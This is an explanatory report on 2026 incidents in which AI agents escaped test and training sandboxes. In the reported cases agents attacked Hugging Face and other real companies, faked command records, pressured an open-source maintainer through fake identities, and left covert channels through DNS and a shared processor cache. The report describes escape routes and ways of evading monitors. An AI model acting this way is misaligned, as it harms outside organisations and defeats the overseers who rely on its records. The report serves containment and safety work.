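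Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another attempt might also show how the scorer works. The disagreement with Hugging Face is therefore fairly small.

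Impossible tasks seem to have started most of the trouble. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

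The agents knew they were doing something wrong. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one justified it with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part in the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this manipulation of a real person. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did so.

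Helping other agents was also a motive. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, occasionally after others pressured them. OpenAI thinks this came from training that rewarded agents for working together. A keeper who assumed that each boxed agent would look after only its own score would have missed this.

None of this required hostility towards Hugging Face or a wish for freedom. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is more worrying than reassuring for containment, because a system that pursues an ordinary goal persistently enough can end up attacking its box.

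The agents also faked results in at least 96 of the records, about 7%, by making the record show something other than what a command had really done. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But the people running a boxed system rely on the same kind of record to find out what it has done, and a successful forgery would be much harder to find.

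### A bad sandbox or a capable escaper

There is a strong case that this was simply a poor sandbox. OpenAI stopped its agents from contacting the internet directly but let them use a service that could, and evidently nothing outside that service reliably limited where it could connect. Agents meant to be isolated from each other all used the same service, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice to share as little as possible. The repairs were also fairly ordinary. On July 20, OpenAI initially cut off all outgoing network access from these workloads, required each to run in a small virtual machine and blocked their access to the package service, which it later removed.

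In the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Another group of agents got back into the package service with a key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage. Both were failures of routine maintenance, but neither played a part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The zero-days are the main evidence that the agents' capability mattered. OpenAI could not have installed a fix for a flaw that JFrog didn't know about, and when it did fix one, its agents soon found another. The agents also got deep into Hugging Face's production systems, which were not part of OpenAI's sandbox, so flaws in the sandbox don't explain how far they got there. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some goals by pooling their work that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

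Two earlier escapes in 2026 suggest the problem was not confined to this setup. In a test at Anthropic, a model told to break out of its sandbox did so. An OpenAI model got past its sandbox's restrictions and posted to a public GitHub project.

The agents were capable enough to find the flaws, but the flaws led to the internet because of how the sandbox was designed. If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages onto a server in advance and then disconnected it from everything except the agents, the same zero-days would have given the agents control of that server but no network route to Hugging Face. Better practice would therefore very probably have prevented this breach, even against agents that could find unknown flaws. Installing every update and fixing each flaw as it turned up would not have been enough.

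This distinction matters more as models improve, because a boundary that depends on a package service having no flaws will get weaker, unlike a missing connection. But the incident didn't test a well-built box, because the agents had an easier way out and so had little reason to try others, such as persuading a member of staff to open a connection.

OpenAI also points to the safeguards it had switched off. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software from its public coding product, and found that attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their earlier level. The same reduction would still leave up to seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might be too few to organise an attack of this size, though it took only one agent to find the login tokens and one to find the first way into Hugging Face.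 The safeguards also can't fully solve the problem, because the test is meant to measure what a model can do without them. OpenAI has since redesigned its research environment, and it had another incident on September 20.

A stricter box can also give agents more reason to attack it. The agent that first tried to get out, on May 8, was filling in a spreadsheet. It needed files stored online but had no internet access, so it could not finish the task honestly. Removing any connection may make other tasks impossible in the same way. Operators therefore need to check that each task can be done with what is inside the box, or at least let the agent report an impossible task without losing reward.

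## Test environments left connected by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service before they could reach Hugging Face. In several other tests in 2026, the models did not need to bypass any restrictions to get online because the test environment was already connected to the internet.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of the runs affected the same one.

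All six used test environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that tests unreleased models for large AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Claude did in fact have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection.

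### Four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for its fictional target to install. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

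An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's systems.

Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident until August because its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. Anthropic reports that the model recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

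In at least three of these incidents, the model went elsewhere after its intended task stalled, much as the OpenAI agents did when given impossible tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that Irregular sometimes deliberately sets a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries.

Giving the model a way to stop might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

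### Whether the models noticed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It had since replayed parts of the first three incidents with small changes to see what affected the models' behaviour.

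Opus 4.7 realised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued. When Anthropic paused one run and questioned the model, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to attack. The table shows how often it then acted against the company in replays.

| Change to the run | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
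| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Telling this model that the target was off limits therefore had a large effect on its behavior, while better evidence that the target was real had almost none. Even in the 23%, it mostly just read data.

Early on, Mythos 5 considered that publishing the package might be a real attack, which it called "NOT okay", but it argued itself out of the idea, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to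 acknowledge the possibility but did not significantly change what it did. It dropped its original route for uploading the package only when a line of output explicitly showed that the host was on the public internet.

The research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign, but when it replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

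These experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that the models were merely deceived. However, the replays start from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may push a model to continue it, and Anthropic relied on other AI systems to grade most of the results. Anthropic also maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is very likely right, since the models used basic techniques and a connection that had been left open.

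### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. In OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full report once it had the facts. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Meta's model hacked a real outside service. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

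Anthropic discovered the problem first and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular says it informed the relevant developers in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. All of these incidents seem to have been discovered because Anthropic searched its old records, which it did only because another developer's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

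Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had invented a company name and checked it, but missed a little-known real domain with the same name. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, but not Anthropic's other three incidents, which came from different exercises and did not depend on the name. The open connection is the better explanation, because none of the incidents could have happened without it.

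Irregular has also been slow to say how far the problem went. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular had already told Google by then, according to the dates Constantin gives. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular's later account still gave no total number of incidents.

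Constantin argues that the incidents were a problem of supplier management rather than model capability, because they came from one misconfigured environment and not from four laboratories separately losing control of four models. This is mostly right about why the environment was left connected, but the replays suggest that the models' own behaviour also contributed to what happened next.

Sharing a supplier has advantages as well as risks. Suppose each testing company has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open. If four developers each use a different company, there is a 19% chance that at least one is exposed, but only about a one in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they share one company, both chances are 5%. Sharing therefore makes failures rarer, but each failure affects every developer. Sharing also meant that when one developer discovered the problem, the others learned of it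 within days. It did not give the developers four independent checks of the same environment, although any of them could have made one.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in late July involving internet access it had allowed on purpose. It had allowed the access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

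AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The worst was an attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

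This resembles an AI-box game with a real gatekeeper, although the agent did not need to be let out and was trying to get a person to accept its code. One refusal is not very reassuring, because an agent can try other projects. AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on July 25, and AISI had relied on general-purpose monitoring without monitoring the test itself as it ran.

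The known rates differ enormously:

| Tests | Runs examined | Runs with unauthorised action on real systems or people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. Every AISI run had internet access, while Anthropic's total probably includes many runs that did not. AISI also counted failed attempts. Its ten runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

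The closest available figure for the Meta and Google cases is Irregular's estimate that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records found no further incidents as serious, leaving the total at seven runs. This suggests that few were missed, but the records are a poor basis for calculating a rate because many had nothing to do with hacking.

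Even at the July review's rate of one in 23,500, a developer that carries out 100,000 runs should expect about four incidents.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI's mistake was to allow open internet access. It had judged this an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

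### How to check that a box is closed

In the Irregular tests, developers passed along a claim about isolation that nobody had properly tested. Factory and power-station operators made the same mistake. They described networks as air-gapped, but inspectors then found that the networks were connected.

As a basic check before a run, the tester tries to contact an outside computer they control from the environment where the agent will run. They then check the outside computer to confirm that nothing arrived. The tester should try every kind of connection, since a blocked web page does not show that other traffic is blocked. Running the same test from a machine known to be online confirms that the test can detect a connection.

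The tester also has to repeat the check from every machine the agent might take over. Anthropic's research model got out through the target machines, which had internet access, so a check from its starting position alone could have missed the opening. The check has to be repeated before each test because settings change and, as Irregular points out, somebody can register a fictional company's domain after the test is written. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even a ten-minute check would have added less than 2% to the running time.

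A connection check finds paths that are already open. It would probably not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, because the service appeared closed until an agent exploited it. To find such flaws, someone has to try to break out of the isolated environment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and, by default, to allow no outside connection except to the model. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that each task can be solved. The rules apply to outside testers that run unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. They are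 a sensible response, though the escape test is reliable only if the model tries its best.

Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. Instructions may become less effective in long runs, however. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

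AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Irregular accepts that it needs a more systematic review before each run and has promised a white paper on good practice. Globes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still work with Irregular.

Monitoring is a useful second layer, but it can fail in ways that a connection check cannot. Anthropic tested several new monitors on records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

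## Training frontier models offline

The incidents at Irregular and AISI happened in tests, but AI models can also go online during training. In reinforcement learning, models practise huge numbers of tasks, and a model that will browse the web for users has to practise browsing. During 2026, OpenAI replaced the live web with a stored copy in this training for its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. In September an agent found a way out of the stored copy, and OpenAI paused training of those models for 11 days.

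### The August rules and their cost

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) requires a stronger sandbox for code written by a model and for any software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also removed shared services that might have flaws, and designed its network controls so that an agent could not reach the internet by compromising a single program or service, as had happened in July with a package service.

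OpenAI was adding isolation to work already under way, so it had to move that work into the new environments piece by piece. In mid-August, much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, was still on hold. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. It wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify the cost of isolation.

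In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a job that would occupy 1,000 chips needs about 1,200. Over ten weeks, the extra computing equals two weeks of the monitored work. Monitoring would therefore save roughly as much computing as it uses if it prevented one two-week pause every ten weeks. This comparison favors monitoring, though, because the chips can do other work during a pause.

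### Replacing the live web

Suppose a practice task asks an agent to find a museum's opening hours and book a ticket. On the live web, the agent's browser loads the museum's site and its booking reaches the museum's server. In an offline version, the developer has saved the pages beforehand and built a searchable index of them. The agent searches the index, opens the saved page in its browser, and submits the form to a simulated booking system on the developer's computers. The agent practises much the same skills, but nothing it does reaches the museum.

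OpenAI calls its training environment an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. They may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

The main advantage of training offline is that agents can't harm a real website while using the access they have been given. Anthropic had found several cases of this kind by October 9, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one, a Claude model got an error from a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in the software and ran its own commands on the university's server. In another, Claude submitted a police tip form with invented information, which a spam filter caught. A stronger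 container would not have helped, because these tests gave the models web access on purpose.

In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent got into private files on an Australian government health portal while looking for information on public spending on medicines, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident nearly eight weeks later and informed the Australian government 12 weeks after it happened.

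Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. In the company's trials, its new tools for blocking unsafe behaviour stopped every reported case, but that is fairly weak evidence that they will stop cases it hasn't seen yet.

A stored web also has disadvantages. It goes out of date, some pages will be missing, and a simulated site can respond only in ways its makers planned for. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, it is still unknown how effective this training will be compared with training on the live web. Missing pages are also a safety problem because they can make a task impossible, as many of the tasks in July were.

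### How an agent got out on September 20

The agent that got out in September had to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agent's search tool returned nothing useful, and that the network blocked it when it tried to contact search engines directly. It then found that the environment's DNS server, which looks up the numerical addresses behind website names, was forwarding requests to the outside. Each lookup sends a little text out and brings a little back, which was enough for the agent to put questions to a public chatbot.

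A public chatbot answers anyone who writes to it, so this covert channel had a ready receiver, unlike the cooling fan signalling in Morse code.

OpenAI was already training offline when this incident happened, although some press accounts describe offline training as its response. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it had removed live internet access and built the offline world before the agent found its way out. The incident therefore shows that one wrong setting could still defeat offline training, a month after OpenAI had said that a single compromise should not be enough.

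Monitoring worked better than it had in July. It flagged the agent about 15 minutes after the first contact with the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run was supposed to stop automatically and didn't, and staff ended it by hand only after about two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are supposed to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they are sure it is a false alarm.

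OpenAI then found that other agents had also reached outside services through DNS. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. According to Mediafax, some alerts were misread because the agent did not get the information it was looking for. Reviewers or their software concluded from this that the attempt to get out had failed, even though requests had reached outside services. An agent can fail at its task and still break containment, so a monitor has to judge the two separately.

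The company added two independent blocks, either of which should stop this kind of access, and limited DNS requests to approved names and types. The second block adds much less protection if both rely on the same mistaken assumption.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a run. It said in November that its "Control Room" can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. With September's timings, this would have ended the run after about 19 minutes if the reviewer had given the order at once. Most of the remaining delay is in noticing the problem. OpenAI resumed training other models on October 1 but does not plan to train the model involved any further.

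### The connections that remain

On October 23 OpenAI described the new arrangement in a post called *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company has changed its standard since the summer and now wants the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. The Anderson panel asked the Air Force for much the same standard in 1972.

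The arrangement is still not an air gap. Diario TI reports OpenAI's explanation that running and monitoring the experiments requires some connections to outside networks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* names three purposes for the connections that OpenAI kept after the July breach:

- *Metrics* are measurements of how a training run is going, such as its speed and the rewards that agents earn.
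- *Logging* keeps a record of what programs and agents do, which staff need in order to investigate an incident.
- *Authentication* checks that a person or program asking for access is who they claim to be.

An agent has no reason to use any of these for its task. But each service, like the package service in July, connects to something outside the boundary, and an agent might be able to use that connection. OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. The company has since installed fixes, tightened its network restrictions and told the suppliers about the flaws.

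Removing these connections entirely would also have a safety drawback, because the people monitoring the agents rely on some of them. Data diodes might partly solve this for metrics and logs, which mostly need to travel outwards, although an agent might still hide information in what it sends. Authentication usually requires a response, so a developer would have to run that service entirely inside the boundary.

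In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This claim is stronger than the October description. The company may have removed the last connections since then, or the phrase may mean only that the models' own traffic cannot get out.

The stored web also needs protection, because agents that can change anything in it can leave messages for one another there, as they did on the package service. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on September 29, therefore tell developers to attack every service a model could touch during training, including the internet cache. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, which would make forged results like those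 in July easier to investigate.

### What the testing agents found

OpenAI used teams of agents, running its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to look for flaws. The agents worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure and received the code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and passing information between environments that should have been separate. Diario TI reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

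The agents found wrong settings and previously unknown flaws. They combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines, which the comparison of sandbox products had favoured over containers. They also moved between internal systems. OpenAI reported the flaws it found in other people's software and contributed fixes to several open-source projects.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression library that Google developed and much other software includes. Malicious compressed data could make an affected system run an attacker's code. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security flaw, but did not release the fix until October 21. An operator who promptly installed every official release would still have been exposed for those eight months. This shows why careful maintenance cannot make a permitted connection completely safe, because some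 program has to unpack the data that crosses it, and the people who run the box usually didn't write that program.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. That is encouraging, but as with the Air Force's tiger teams, it doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own systems, and now considers the results when deciding whether a training run may go ahead.

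### Messages through a shared processor cache

In one experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged made-up secrets without using a network. The machines shared a processor and its cache, which the Spectre attacks had also used to leak secrets. One model changed what was in the cache, and the other worked out the message by timing its own reads.

This is the same problem as Lampson's tax program, with an AI model at each end. Before this experiment, the argument that boxed agents might signal through shared hardware rested on theory and on attacks by human researchers. The experiment shows that current models can do it, but not that they would choose to, because OpenAI had asked its testing agents to look for ways of communicating.

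The channel also doesn't lead to the internet, but isolated agents can use it to pool what they know, as the July agents did on their message board. Even a slow channel can carry a password or the location of a flaw.

Running each agent on its own processor would close the channel, but would be very expensive with tens of thousands of agents. Engadget reports that OpenAI instead added checks to its monitoring to detect models that are trying to collaborate. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as models write out their plans in their reasoning. The monitoring would be weaker against models that coordinate without mentioning it, and the virtual machines would not close the channel, because they share the cache in the underlying hardware.

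### Whether any route could be hidden

OpenAI's summary of the campaign is more reassuring than the list of flaws. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, the company says its agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". This is compatible with the finding that the agents got limited internet access through almost every support service, because it means the routes they found were either difficult to use or visible to OpenAI's monitors.

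The test behind the claim was demanding in one respect, because the agents had code and configuration details that an escaping agent might have to discover for itself. But the claim depends on monitoring as much as on isolation, and there are reasons to doubt the monitoring. On September 20 the agent was noticed, but it still had more than two hours after the alert. METR and Redwood Research announced on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but Diario TI notes that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

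Published security notices confirm that some of the flaws and repairs are real, but not that the whole arrangement works. To confirm that, outsiders would have to attack the repaired arrangement themselves, with comparable models and computing power.

### The open letter

Academic scientists had by then called for stricter isolation. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) had 420 signatories by October 13. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Thomas Dietterich and the security researchers Dan Boneh, Lorrie Cranor and Herbert Bos. They make three recommendations:

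1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models with hacking abilities should immediately adopt containment that gives high assurance, and should at first air-gap these models by default.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise good practice for systems that need more outside access than an air gap allows. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
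3. Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failures to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The letter defines air-gapping as disconnecting from the internet, which is looser than having no outside network connection. OpenAI's offline training nearly meets the looser definition but does not meet the stricter one while its support services can still contact outside networks.

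The third recommendation is probably the easiest to justify. Several of the 2026 incidents became known only because one company searched its old records after another's disclosure. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A public record would also supply some of the figures missing for air-gapped networks, though it would leave out failures that developers never notice.

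The first is harder to apply because it covers organisations that deploy these models as well as those that train them, and many customers buy a coding agent to work on connected systems. The signatories partly allow for this by asking that a connected model's freedom to act be balanced against people's limited ability to predict what it will do, but they leave the proposed body to work out how.

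### The dispute over air-gapping

After the incidents, many people asked why the laboratories didn't simply unplug their models. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that nearly every post he wrote on X drew five to ten comments asking this. He replied that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. Every change can open a connection or require one. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he still considered sandboxing tractable, though not as simple as it sounds.

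UNN reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a physical air gap would practically require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security benefit would justify this burden for a company if no others did the same.

Adler's objection is strong against sealing off individual buildings, but a separate network can span many. The Pentagon's classified networks connected bases around the world. A developer could run private lines from its offices to its data centres and give each researcher a second computer for that network. This would still be expensive, and staff would have to carry in outside code and data, which is how agent.btz got into the Pentagon's networks.

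OpenAI has chosen something in between, at least for now:

| Arrangement | What agents can reach | How researchers connect | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web with filters | Real websites | Remotely | Agents can do harm without escaping |
| Stored web with support connections | Saved pages and simulated applications | Remotely | Flaws in the support services |
| Full air gap | Saved pages and simulated applications | On site or over a private network | People and what they carry across |

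Moving from the first row to the second removes the largest risk, and researchers can stay where they are. Most of the drawbacks Adler describes come with moving from the second row to the third. That move also removes less risk than the first, but the September incident and the flaws in the support services suggest that the added protection is quite valuable for the most capable models.

His point about acting alone also applies to less drastic steps. The developer bears the burden of isolation, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face or the Australian government. Anthropic restricted its own evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, which reduces the disadvantage, and common rules could reduce it further.

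The argument about cost reflects a disagreement about what caused the 2026 escapes. One view is that they were ordinary engineering failures that stronger sandboxes and better procedures would have prevented. The other is that they show developers need models whose behaviour they can predict. The letter's signatories accept both. The cryptographer Matthew Green tries to weigh the arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), and the history he recounts contains evidence for each side. For example, OpenAI had left a known Linux kernel flaw unpatched in July, which was plainly an engineering failure.

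Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that make a model copy them into text for other models to read. Nobody had seen one spread outside a laboratory when he wrote. A network barrier would do little against them if agents are allowed to exchange text, because the instructions are in the text itself. Whoever controls that exchange has to recognise the instructions, or the models have to refuse to follow them.

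The engineering view explains the known escapes quite well. In both July and September, the agents got out through a connection that a stricter design would not have had. The view is weaker as a general answer, because each redesign has still left some connection that people needed, and models are getting better at finding flaws in the connections that remain.

### After the model goes online

Offline training protects the outside world only while the model is training. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning do not cover deployment. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once people start using the model, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. It requires a safety review before each new stage.

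The risk rises before public release. According to OpenAI, employees who use a new model for their own work can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's code, internal systems and Slack messages. A model that would have tried to break out of isolation during training may then already have much of the access that escaping would have given it.

Releasing a model also creates many more chances for something to go wrong. If an agent took an unauthorised action in one task in a million, and its users gave it ten million tasks a day, it would take about ten such actions every day. Most might be as harmless as a badly filled-in form. A test with a few thousand tasks would probably have missed the problem.

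Developers can use offline training to study a model's behaviour as well as to contain it. They can put a poorly protected database in the simulated web, see whether an agent breaks into it, and penalise the agent if it does, without any risk to a real company. OpenAI's guidelines recommend penalising models that try to hack their environments. Such training carries over only if the model behaves the same way on the live web as it did on the simulated one.

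Offline training may make a model more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 reasoned its way into treating real systems as simulated. A model trained only on saved pages and simulated applications would have been right to think so throughout its training, and might go on thinking so after release. Nobody seems to have tested whether offline training makes this mistake more common, but the September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which training cannot continue.

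OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A developer that withholds a model keeps the protection of isolation but gives up the income from releasing it, and competitors may release a similar model in the meantime.
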